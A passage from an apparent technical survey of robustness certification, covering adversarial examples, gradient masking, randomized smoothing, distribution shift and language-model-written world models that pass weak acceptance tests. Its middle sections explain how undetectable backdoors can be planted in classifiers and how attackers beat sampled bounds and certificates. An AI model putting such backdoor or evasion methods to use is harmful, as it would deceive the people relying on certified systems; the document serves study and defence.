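Their method still needs Lipschitz constants for the dynamics and for the barrier's gradient, because a computer records each run only at separate moments and the barrier condition could fail between them. They use these constants to make the condition stricter by an amount proportional to the time between recordings. In the jet-engine test, they estimated the constants with Wood and Zhang's method, so the stated confidence again does not account for the chance that an estimate is too low.

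But a safety factor requires much less extra data here, because the constants only have to cover gaps in time, which has one dimension. Multiplying both constants by 5 requires recording each run five times as often, however many state variables there are. An engineer who doubts the estimates can therefore use a large factor.

### Using known structure instead

Some methods replace the constant with knowledge of the system's form. Samari and colleagues point out that scenario and Lipschitz methods both need many separate experiments, which makes them suitable mainly for simulators. If the dynamics have a known form, such as linear equations with unknown coefficients, a single recorded run can be enough. The run must be varied enough to determine the system's behaviour, which the engineer can check with a simple calculation on the data.

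Another useful property is monotonicity: if one state starts above another, it stays above. A room with a fixed heater setting is monotone because a warmer start makes the room warmer at every later time. Without noise, checking the coldest and warmest starting temperatures covers every temperature in between, so no Lipschitz constant is needed. But the engineer has to know from physics, not from samples, that the system is monotone or linear.

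## Do these bounds hold against an adversary?

A statistical bound limits the probability that an input drawn from the sampling distribution fails, but an attacker needs only one failing input. Attackers search for one, usually by following the network's gradient, and may quickly find an input that random tests would practically never hit. The bound is still true, but it doesn't limit the attacker's chance of success.

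### How one gradient can beat any number of samples

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to any given direction. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. In d dimensions, the probability of a cosine of t or more is at most exp(−d · t²/2). For a small colour photograph with 3,072 input values, the probability of a cosine of 0.2 or more is therefore at most exp(−61.4), or about 2 in 10²⁷.

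A network with a single ReLU neuron can exploit this. Let s be the distance an input has moved in one particular direction, and let the margin be

g = 1 − 0.5 · s − 49.5 · ReLU(s − 0.2).

The margin starts at 1 and falls at a rate of 0.5 until s reaches 0.2. It then falls at a rate of 50 and reaches zero at s = 0.218.

Suppose an engineer samples points from the ball of radius 1 around the original image. A point is in the steep part only if the cosine between its direction and the dangerous direction is at least 0.2, so no sample of feasible size will include one. Every sampled gradient has a norm of exactly 0.5, and the engineer concludes that L is 0.5. The formula m/L then gives a radius of 2, which the engineer cuts to 1 because the samples cover only that ball. The network's predictions at the sampled points are all correct, so testing them would not reveal the problem either.

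An attacker can find the dangerous direction exactly by computing one gradient at the original image, and a step of 0.22 in that direction changes the prediction. The failing region here is much larger than the narrow spike between samples, since it contains every input beyond a flat boundary. Random sampling still misses it because random steps from the image hardly move towards the boundary.

The attacker succeeds in this example because the gentle slope points towards the steep one. If the margin were flat until s = 0.2, the first gradient would be zero and the attacker would have to search another way, so a failed attack does not prove safety.

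### What errors in random noise reveal

Random tests can still give a rough idea of how close the nearest adversarial example is. Take a linear classifier, which has a flat boundary, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can change the prediction, and this part also has standard deviation σ. If the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, the distance from the original image to the boundary is

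−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, consider 3,072 inputs and σ = 0.1. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 away from the original. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the nearest error is only 0.23 away, more than 20 times closer. Cutting the error rate to one in a billion would increase that distance only to 0.60. At that rate, an engineer who tested a hundred million noisy copies would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure, but an attacker could still succeed with a change about one-ninth the size of the typical noise.

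Real networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues measured how well the formula predicts the distance to a real network's nearest error. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1 per cent error rate. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated steps along the gradient. On CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 classes, the distance to the nearest error they found was close to the linear prediction for most images.

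For a photo of a panda, the network classified 0.1 per cent of noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong class found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for a poodle error. An estimate based on one kind of noise error can therefore greatly overstate the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

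For images with Gaussian noise, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a firmer link between the error rate and the distance to the nearest error. If any classifier gets a share μ of an image's noisy copies wrong, at least half of all the copies are within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, that distance is about 0.23. The result applies to typical noisy copies, not to the clean image at their centre.

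The link between errors in noise and adversarial robustness has exceptions for clean images. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training made a digit classifier more robust to small changes but did not reduce its errors in noise. The classifier's decision boundary was far from linear. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 also moved errors farther from the images than the formula predicted.

In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) later used an artificial image task with a known boundary between the classes. With nearly unlimited training data, ordinary test errors were mostly close to that boundary, on images that people also find difficult. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes, so ordinary test errors are a poor guide to where an attacker will succeed. Training with Gaussian noise reduced adversarial errors by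 about 90 per cent, as did restricting the attacker to images the task could produce.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking can make a gradient-based attack fail by hiding a network's errors without moving them farther from the input. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine uncertified defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on this effect. The paper also describes ways to get around it.

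The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three causes. A defence may include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. It may add randomness, which changes the gradient from run to run. Or it may run the input through so many steps that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

Masking, whether deliberate, as in Goodfellow's staircase example, or accidental, can also lower an estimate of the Lipschitz constant based on sampled gradients. A failed gradient attack and a low estimate then seem to be independent evidence of robustness, even though masking caused both.

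One warning sign of gradient obfuscation is that attacks using only the network's outputs succeed where gradient attacks fail, as *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains. Researchers also use a checklist of five common signs. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that the checklist doesn't cover every case, so passing it is not conclusive.

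Testing in random noise is a useful extra check because it needs no gradients. Ford and colleagues tried it on several published defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and reducing the number of colour levels. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. If a defence is supposed to move errors farther from the input but the network still makes just as many errors in noise, there is reason to doubt the defence, although the digit classifier shows that a real improvement can also fail this test.

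### Networks with deliberately hidden failures

Ordinary training may rarely produce failures that are hard to find, but a malicious developer can plant them. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key change the network's output. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier. The developer could secretly sell applicants a small change to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, that guarantees approval. The classifier would still pass the bank's random checks.

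The first of two main results applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and nearly all cryptography depends on their existence. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature. Without the signing key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the original and altered networks differ. Someone who inspects the weights might still notice the part that checks signatures.

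The second result is a way to hide the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to certain networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed. The developer runs the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For networks that use cosines, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. For ReLU networks, the proof assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a pattern planted in random data, is hard.

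These theorems limit what an estimated constant can establish, because an estimator is itself an efficient algorithm. If it gave noticeably higher constants for networks with a hidden backdoor of the second kind, it would detect the backdoor, which the theorem rules out. So it must give practically the same results for clean and altered networks. If the clean network is robust and gets a certificate, the altered one gets the same certificate, which is false. The argument resembles the one about two robots with identical data, except that here the engineer has the whole network but lacks the computing time.

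A sound certifier can't issue a false certificate, and it can't tell a network with an undetectable backdoor from a clean one, so it can't certify either. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore describe undetectable backdoors as a major obstacle to certifying robustness. This matters mainly when the user doesn't trust whoever trained the network. The user could ask for proof that the developer trained the network correctly, but that proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training.

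According to a later paper, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), the key in the lattice construction gives its owner no special power, because someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides. The backdoor is still undetectable.

One construction alters a network's weights to give the owner of a key an advantage that others provably lack, under standard cryptographic assumptions. It works on deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The altered weights follow almost the same probability distribution as unaltered ones, so even unlimited computing power would hardly help to tell them apart.

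The backdoor makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output, which is the opposite of what an ordinary adversarial example does. A Lipschitz constant limits how far apart outputs can be but not how close together, so even a proved constant doesn't prevent this attack. It could, for example, make a system treat two different objects as a match.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on attackers who plant a backdoor only through the labels of training examples. If training can teach the network which inputs should trigger the backdoor, a defender can learn the same rule by running the same training on labelled examples, using no more of them than the attacker did. This is consistent with the 2022 results, where the developer plants the backdoor by adding a signature check to the network or tampering with the random numbers, not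 through the labels. The result also doesn't help an engineer who has only random samples, because the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and random samples may contain none.

### Randomized smoothing

Sampling can support a guarantee against an adversary if the engineer changes the system being certified. Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier with one that adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the original classifier on each, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the largest radius within which this method can guarantee that no change to the input alters the answer, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

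Let p be the probability that the original classifier returns class A on a noisy copy of the input x. If an attacker moves x by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The proof finds the classifier for which this move does the most damage:

1. The worst classifier has to return A on a share p of the original cloud, so it can return other classes on only a share 1 − p.
2. To do the most damage, it gives the wrong answers where the moved cloud is densest relative to the original one.
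3. For Gaussian noise, that ratio depends only on the distance in the direction of the move, and it rises steadily. The worst region is therefore everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the move.
4. That boundary was σ · Φ⁻¹(p) away from x. After the move, it is r closer, so the probability of A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability.
5. Class A keeps a majority as long as this is above one half, which means that r is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

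This result fits the formula m/L, with Φ⁻¹(p) as the margin m. A related theorem, which Cohen and colleagues cite, shows that this margin has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any original classifier. The engineer chooses σ, so nobody has to estimate L. Only the margin is unknown, and it depends only on p, a probability that can be bounded by random sampling.

The formula also matches the one for noise errors, and both give 0.23 when σ = 0.1 and the error rate is 1 per cent. This is the distance to the nearest error for a linear classifier, and a distance within which a smoothed classifier's prediction can't change. Failures that would be dangerous in the original network only reduce the majority in the smoothed classifier's vote.

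In practice, Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 new ones to bound its probability from below, by the Clopper-Pearson method. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure declines to certify. Suppose σ is 0.25 and the classifier returns A for 99,000 of the 100,000 copies. The lower bound on p at 99.9 per cent confidence is about 98.9 per cent, which gives

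r = 0.25 × 2.29 ≈ 0.57.

Knowing that p was exactly 99 per cent would raise the radius only to 0.58. The certificate covers every change smaller than 0.57, including one that an attacker chooses. The 99.9 per cent is the confidence in that radius, and if the radius is valid, no change within it can violate the guarantee. The usual worry about the sampling distribution does not apply, because the engineer generates the noise and knows its distribution.

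### The price of the guarantee

The certificate applies to an exact vote over infinitely many noisy copies, which no computer can run. A deployed system has to sample new copies for each prediction, so it may abstain or occasionally return the wrong class. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25 and 99.9 per cent confidence, Cohen and colleagues' system abstained on 12 per cent of images when it used 100 copies and on 1 per cent when it used 10,000. An attacker can also make abstention likely by moving an image to just inside the certified radius, where the vote may be almost tied.

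Certification is slow. It took 110 seconds per ImageNet photo in 2019, and *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 photos takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. The certified radius also grows slowly with the number of copies sampled. For σ = 0.25, the largest possible radius, reached when all copies get the same answer, is 0.95 with 100,000 copies and 1.09 with a million.

These radii are small in everyday terms. A Euclidean radius of 1 allows a change of 255 brightness levels in one pixel or 8 levels in each of 1,000 pixels. A radius of 0.5, spread evenly over every value in an ImageNet photo, allows each to change by about a third of one level. Moving the camera slightly would change the image far more. *Position* (2025) argues more broadly, in its full title, that certified robustness "does not (yet) imply model security".

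A larger σ gives larger radii but makes the photos harder to recognise. Most classifiers therefore need training on noisy images, and even then they make errors. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.15 and reached 99.9 per cent accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5 per cent on noisy test images.

Each certificate also has its own chance of error. At 99.9 per cent confidence, an average of up to ten in every 10,000 certificates may be wrong. An attacker who can request certificates for 1,000 inputs could have as much as a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one false certificate. If all 100,000 copies agree, reducing the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the radius only from 0.95 to 0.91. The noise must also be unpredictable to the attacker, who could otherwise search for inputs on which that particular sample is misleading.

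Finally, the proof assumes exact arithmetic. A computer rounds the sum of the image and the noise, and the last digits of the result can contain traces of the original image. A malicious developer could design a classifier that uses those digits to answer differently for two neighbouring images. The vote could then change faster than the theorem allows, so, as with Murray's altered digit classifier, the program could be wrong even though the theorem is correct. This is unlikely to happen by accident, and an engineer can avoid it by using noise with a limited set of exact values and a proof for that noise.

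### Recent results

Researchers have improved smoothing by removing most of the noise from each copy before classifying it. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together serve as the original classifier. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) add a second smoothed network that chooses the noise level for each image. The proof requires the chosen level to stay the same throughout the certified ball, so they certify that choice too and report the smaller of the two radii. They divide the permitted chance of error between the two certificates. A computer has checked their proofs in the Lean proof language.

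The table gives the percentage of ImageNet test photos that each system classified correctly and certified at the given radius. The figures for Cohen and colleagues use the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues | Denoiser, σ = 0.5 | Denoiser, σ = 1 | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 64.4 | 47.8 | 60.6 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 52.4 | 37.4 | 48.0 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 0 | 24.0 | 17.0 |

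The zero results from a limit of the sampling. With the 10,000 copies used for the last three columns, the largest certifiable radius at σ = 0.5 is about 1.6, even if every copy agrees. Sun and colleagues avoid this limit by using more noise for some images, but a fixed σ of 0.5 does better at the two smaller radii. On small photos, their method took 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 14.1 seconds for standard smoothing.

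Other researchers try to avoid most of the sampling. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the results of the vote and corrects its predictions by conformal calibration. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also proposes certificates that need less computation, with "marginal guarantees". A marginal guarantee holds on average over inputs from some distribution, so it can fail when an attacker chooses the starting input, whereas the standard certificate gives the same confidence for any starting input.

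Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace the noisy runs with a formula. They approximate the network as linear around the image, derive a distribution of class probabilities, and draw 100,000 samples from it. This takes 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 photo instead of 9.8.

Lin and colleagues' results suggest that most of these certificates are false. For classifiers trained without noise, with σ = 0.5, ordinary smoothing gave a correct, certified answer for only 8.4 per cent of photos even at a radius of zero, while the formula gave one for 85.4 per cent. Both methods are supposed to estimate the same vote, and ordinary smoothing does so by running the network, so the difference suggests an error in the formula, although Lin and colleagues take it as an improvement. Noise at this level typically moves a CIFAR-10 photo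 by about 28, much too far to rely on a linear approximation. The confidence bound accounts for sampling error but not for error in the formula.

### Can averaging remove a backdoor?

Smoothing limits the effect of any small change to the input, so it also weakens backdoors that rely on small changes. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed this defense in 2022, and their argument doesn't assume the network can be trusted. But the noise must be much larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. A developer who knows the noise level can build a backdoor triggered by a larger change, and adding more noise may make the classifier useless.

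A second problem is that smoothing certifies that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. A malicious developer targeting one input can make the network give the wrong answer everywhere around it. The vote will then be wrong but still have a large certified radius.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by querying the network far from the suspicious input. The paper illustrates the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To calculate x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. The chance that any of the three answers is wrong is at most 45 per cent, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result gives the correct sum.

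The same approach can remove a backdoor without detecting it, but only if the correct answers have a suitable structure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for several cases, including when the answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. Nobody has shown that the labels of photographs have such a structure.

### Is robustness to most changes a worthwhile goal?

In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) propose training networks to withstand most small changes rather than every one. They argue that adversarial training, which uses the worst changes an attack can find, is too conservative and sacrifices accuracy on ordinary inputs. Their method also takes considerably less computation.

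The case for aiming at probabilistic robustness has theoretical support. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which restates the argument, reports that in high-dimensional settings a probabilistically robust classifier can be as accurate on ordinary inputs as the best possible classifier. Learning one also takes no more examples than ordinary training, while adversarial learning can require arbitrarily many. More recent work includes a benchmark, *PRBench* (2025), and new training methods such as *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026).

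The geometry of random directions helps explain why robustness to random changes is so easy to achieve. In 3,072 dimensions, a random change of length 1 typically moves an input only about 0.02 towards any given flat boundary, and the chance that it moves the input by more than 0.11 is about one in a billion. A classifier can therefore withstand nearly all random changes of length 1 if its boundary is just 0.11 away, but an attacker who chooses the direction can easily cross that boundary with a change of the same length.

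Ford and colleagues' results predate this proposal but are the main evidence against using it for security. They argue that "errors on corrupted images already imply that our models are not secure". They found that a network that misclassifies 1 per cent of noisy images will usually have an adversarial example nearby. The loan classifier is an even clearer case, since a bank could find it robust to nearly all random changes while the developer was selling the changes that do alter its decisions.

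The right goal depends on whether an adversary chooses the inputs. For a camera that has to cope with sensor noise, the goal should be a low probability of failure, and it makes little sense to sacrifice accuracy to withstand changes that will almost never occur. But people trying to get past a fraud filter or a malware detector look for exactly those changes, so these systems need to withstand them.

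Probabilistic robustness can also help achieve adversarial robustness, because smoothing needs a classifier that is right on most noisy copies of an image. If a network is right on 99 per cent of copies at σ = 0.25, an attacker may still find an error very close to the original image. But if the network classifies the image by a vote over noisy copies, no change smaller than 0.58 can alter the result of the exact vote.

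## Do these bounds hold when the inputs come from a different distribution?

A statistical bound can also fail without an attacker if the inputs in deployment differ from those in the test. Engineers who tested a car mostly in summer know little about how it handles snow. The bound still holds for the test distribution, but how well it applies in deployment depends on how much the two distributions differ.

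### The density-ratio bound

Suppose no input is more than k times as likely in deployment as in testing. Any group of inputs is then at most k times as common in deployment, including the group on which the network fails. So

failure probability in deployment ≤ k · ε.

With ε = 10⁻⁴ and k = 1,000, the limit is 10 per cent. Lowering it to 10⁻⁴ would require testing to a failure probability of 10⁻⁷, which takes about 30 million clean tests instead of 30,000. Nobody can improve on this formula without knowing where the failures are, because they may all lie among the inputs that became k times as common.

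The value of k can grow very quickly with the number of inputs. If each of 784 independent brightness values has a ratio of up to 1.1, the ratio for the whole image can reach 1.1⁷⁸⁴, or about 3 × 10³². Some shifts have no finite k. For example, if the mean of a Gaussian input moves, the ratio grows without limit in the tail. A bound may still exist if the engineer knows the exact shift, which is how randomized smoothing works. Moving Gaussian noise by one standard deviation can raise a failure probability of 0.01 per cent to at most 0.33 per cent.

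If deployment includes inputs that the test could not produce, the ratio of their deployment probability to their test probability is infinite, and the bound does not limit how often the network fails on them. If 2 per cent of deployment inputs are new in this way, the network may fail on all of that 2 per cent, however many tests it has passed.

An estimated Lipschitz constant fails in a similar way when an engineer fits it on one region and uses it on another. If the engineer estimates tanh's local constant on the range 1.5 to 2.5 and uses it near zero, the certified radius is about 5.5 times too large, and more samples from the original range would not reveal the error. A similar gap in the measurements caused Huang and colleagues' simulated robot to run into an obstacle.

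Unlike ε, a proved constant depends only on the region, so it stays valid if some inputs in that region become more common. But outside the region, no equivalent of k limits the damage.

### Reweighting the tests

If the engineer knows the density ratio at every input, old test results can still give a valid bound for the new distribution. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows how to do this for conformal prediction. The ordinary split method counts every calibration score equally, while the paper's method weights each score by the density ratio at its input. It also includes the new input's weight, attached to an infinitely large score. The threshold is the smallest value such that scores at or below it carry at least a share 1 − α of the total weight.

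The infinite score protects against inputs that the calibration data hardly cover. If the weights of 999 calibration examples add up to 999 and α is 0.01, a new input with a weight above about 10 makes up more than 1 per cent of the total weight. The threshold then becomes infinite, and the error range is valid but useless because it includes every possible answer.

The method requires three things:

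- The engineer knows the density ratio, at least up to a constant factor.
- Deployment includes no inputs that were impossible in calibration.
- The relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same.

Reweighting can correct a fraud filter for a new mix of transactions, but not if a previously innocent kind of transaction becomes fraudulent. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also applies the weighting to label shift, in which the answers change in frequency but the inputs that go with each answer stay the same.

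Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements of NASA aerofoils, with five input variables. They aimed for error ranges that contain the true answer 90 per cent of the time. To create a shift, they resampled the test data with known weights, and they averaged the results over 5,000 random splits of the data:

| Test data | Method | True answer within range |
|---|---|---|
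| No shift | Ordinary | 90.2% |
| Shifted | Ordinary | 82.2% |
| Shifted | Weighted, true ratio | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Weighted, estimated ratio | 91.0% |

To estimate the ratio, they trained a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from deployment inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of coming from deployment, the ratio is proportional to p/(1 − p). This worked well, but the conditions were favourable. Each input had only five variables, and one of the two classifiers they tried, logistic regression, had exactly the right form for the artificial shift. The other, a random forest, sometimes gave p = 1, which makes the ratio infinite, so they capped p at 0.99.

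### When the ratio is an estimate

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes weighted coverage as exact with the true weights and approximate with weights close to them. But an engineer who has estimated the weights usually can't tell how close they are to the true ones.

In *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi (2026) examines what the weighted method guarantees for the calibration sample actually drawn, rather than on average over all possible samples. The number of calibration examples required depends on the size of the shift. For a failure rate of at most 5 per cent, 95 per cent confidence and k = 4, Pournaderi's simplest bound needs 9,600 examples to be of any use, while a sharper one needs 1,100.

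The largest ratio can overstate the difficulty. In Pournaderi's main example, a subgroup makes up 0.05 per cent of the calibration population but about 1 per cent of the deployment population. The ratio is 21 for this subgroup and 0.99 for everyone else. A bound based on k = 21 divides the effective size of the calibration set by 21. But the target allows failures on 5 per cent of deployment, about five times the subgroup's share. The average ratio over the 5 per cent of deployment where it is highest therefore matters most. That average is 5.2, so the calibration set is worth about a fifth of its size.

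Even this sharper bound requires a known limit on the ratio, v. Pournaderi warns that "an empirical maximum of v is not a certified supremum". Estimating a Lipschitz constant from the steepest sampled slope has the same problem.

If the ratio is an estimate, the failure probability may exceed the bound by up to half the estimate's average absolute error, which is unknown. Pournaderi points out that the true and estimated ratios correspond to two deployment distributions with identical calibration data. No procedure that uses only those data and the estimate can determine which distribution the inputs will come from. An engineer who can prove upper and lower limits on the ratio at every input recovers a full guarantee, but with wider error ranges.

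### Bounds over a ball of distributions

An engineer who doesn't know the ratio can instead assume that the deployment distribution lies within some distance of the test distribution, and require the bound to hold for every distribution within that distance. Erdoğan and Iyengar extended scenario optimization this way in 2006, and Cauchois and colleagues later did the same for conformal prediction. For distances based on density ratios, the engineer works out how small ε must be in testing to keep the worst case below the target, then applies the ordinary method with that smaller ε.

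The choice of distance matters a great deal. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio in deployment, and the chi-squared divergence is the ratio's average squared deviation from 1 in testing. In this table, each ball is just large enough to include Pournaderi's subgroup shift:

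| Assumption | Worst case in deployment if tests establish 10⁻⁴ | What tests must establish for 10⁻⁴ in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 21 | 0.21% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Chi-squared divergence at most 0.2 | 0.46% | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence at most 0.022 | 0.68% | about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| Total variation at most 0.01 | 1.01% | impossible |

The last row is impossible because a total variation of 0.01 allows 1 per cent of deployment inputs to be of a new kind that always fails. The Kullback-Leibler row is possible in theory, but no test could establish a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

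The Wasserstein distance r measures how far, on average, one would have to move the test inputs to turn them into deployment inputs. It allows for new inputs, as long as they are close to old ones. At most a share r/d of the inputs can move by more than d, so

failure probability in deployment ≤ share of the test distribution within d of a failure + r/d.

The engineer again needs a Lipschitz constant, L, to find out which tests are within d of a failure. A test with a margin above L · d is more than d away from any failure. With r = 0.01, d = 0.5 and L = 4, a margin of 2 is enough, and r/d adds 2 percentage points to the bound. If L is really 10, a margin of 2 rules out failures only within 0.2, so d must fall to 0.2 and the added term rises to 5 percentage points.

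The radius of the ball is therefore another constant that someone has to supply. Before deployment, it has to be a forecast because there are no data to estimate it from. After deployment, a finite sample can still miss a rare group of inputs with a very high ratio, just as it can miss a narrow spike. The error in an estimated Wasserstein distance generally shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/d) for n samples in d dimensions, the same slow rate as in a search for a function's maximum.

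### Why optimization shifts the distribution

An optimizer can shift the input distribution even if nothing in the outside world changes. It searches for the inputs that score best, which can include inputs that score well only because the model is wrong about them.

Suppose a planner compares 200 random plans at each step and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. If one random plan in 10,000 looks best because of a prediction error, the planner picks such a plan about 2 per cent of the time. If it replans 80 times with new candidates, the chance that it picks at least one such plan is 80 per cent. Choosing the best of n random plans makes any plan at most n times as likely to be picked as in a single random draw, so k is at most 200 for each choice. A planner that keeps refining its best candidates can exceed this limit.

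Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, studied this effect in code world models, which are programs written by a language model to predict how a system will respond to each action. A conventional planner uses the program to choose actions, and developers accept the program if it reproduces a sample of recorded behaviour.

The simplest test system is a simulated cart on a line. It starts near 0 and moves for 80 steps. A small reward is on the left and a large one is on the right, but a wall at position 8 stops the cart before it can reach the large one. The acceptance test is 40 runs with random actions.

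Aguilar Martín began with a hand-written program that was exact except that it left out the wall. Only 1.14 per cent of random runs reach the wall, so the chance that all 40 miss it is

(1 − 0.0114)⁴⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

A planner using this program drove the cart into the wall in every episode and kept pushing, because the program predicted a large reward on the other side. Its average return was 0.02. The same planner with a correct model went left and earned 17.77.

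Forty clean runs show with 95 per cent confidence that at most 7 per cent of random runs reach the wall. This bound was correct, since the true rate was 1.14 per cent. But the planner raised the rate to 100 per cent, so k was at least 88. Multiplying the 7 per cent bound by 88 gives a figure far above 100 per cent, which rules nothing out.

Tightening the test's tolerance does not help, because the program is exact everywhere except at the wall. A smooth error is easier to detect. If the system and the program both have a Lipschitz constant of at most L and differ by η at some point, they differ by more than the tolerance τ everywhere within (η − τ)/(2L) of that point. If both were as smooth as the cart's ordinary motion, an error as large as the one at the wall would extend 1.65 in every direction.

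The harm also depends on the planner. Aguilar Martín tried the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly narrows its search around the best plans found so far. On the cart, it did equally well with and without the wall in its model. When it planned from the start, only 18 of its 1.28 million simulated runs crossed the wall, compared with about 8 per cent for the original planner. It had not found the distant reward, and it could miss a real one for the same reason.

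### Programs written by language models

Aguilar Martín then gave two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the 40 recorded runs, none of which reached the wall, and a description of the cart that didn't mention the wall. The models wrote 20 programs in separate samples. All 20 left out the wall and passed the test, and the planner got stuck every time.

When the runs did include an obstacle, the models usually recovered the rule on the cart and on a pendulum with a hard stop, where 105 of 111 programs were exact. But when the obstacle was a two-dimensional region, none of 156 programs recovered it.

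In these experiments, the same 40 runs were used to write and test the program. Testing on 40 new runs would lower the chance of missing the wall from 63 to 40 per cent. The test can also pass a program that contains a rule the model invented. Anthropic's Claude wrote a pendulum program with a second stop that did not exist, and the program passed because no recorded run had gone that far in that direction. When another sample covered that side, the test rejected the same kind of program.

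### A certificate for the wrong region

Aguilar Martín also worked out what the 40 runs can certify about the cart if the system and the program both have a Lipschitz constant of at most L. The certificate covers the states and actions possible after one step:

1. Divide this region into 36 cells, so that no coordinate differs by more than 0.363 within a cell.
2. Use separate simulations to show that 40 random runs will visit every cell with at least 95 per cent confidence.
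3. At each visited point, the program and the system agree to within 0.01. Moving to another point in the cell changes each output by at most 0.363 · L, so they differ by at most 0.01 + 2 · 0.363 · L anywhere in the region.

Without the wall, the cart's constant is 1.27. If the program's constant is no higher, its error is at most 0.93. Leaving out the wall causes an error of 4.2, and the formula gives that value when L = 5.77. So if both constants are at most 5.77, the test will detect an error that large in this region, with 95 per cent confidence.

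This is a broad class of programs, but it excludes the wall, because the cart's speed jumps to zero on contact and no finite L exists there. The region also extends only about 0.53 from the origin, far short of the wall.

To see whether the certificate mattered for planning, Aguilar Martín recorded the states and actions for which the misled planner queried the program. Only 1.9 per cent of the 1.3 million queries fell in a box where position and speed were both between −1 and 1. This share appears in the paper alongside the limit of 5.77, but the box is 6.7 times larger than the region where that limit holds. For the whole box, the same 40 runs support a limit of only about 2.1. The smaller region lies inside the box, so the certificate, though valid, covered at most 1.9 per cent of the planner's queries.

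One remedy that needs no density ratio is for the planner to compare each prediction with what happens and stop relying on plans that pass through a place where a prediction failed. On the cart, one collision was enough to get the planner unstuck. Measured against random actions, it then lost 70 per cent of the attainable return instead of all of it, because reaching the wall and coming back took time. With the wall at 2, it lost 29 per cent. In a two-dimensional field with sticky patches, the remedy failed in 7 of 20 episodes at the hardest setting. It also suits only systems that can survive the first failure.

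### When the set of realistic inputs is itself learned

For some systems, engineers don't know which inputs are possible. For example, a recurrent policy chooses actions using a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises what it has observed so far. Most lists of numbers don't correspond to any history the policy could experience, so testing the policy on random ones gives misleading results.

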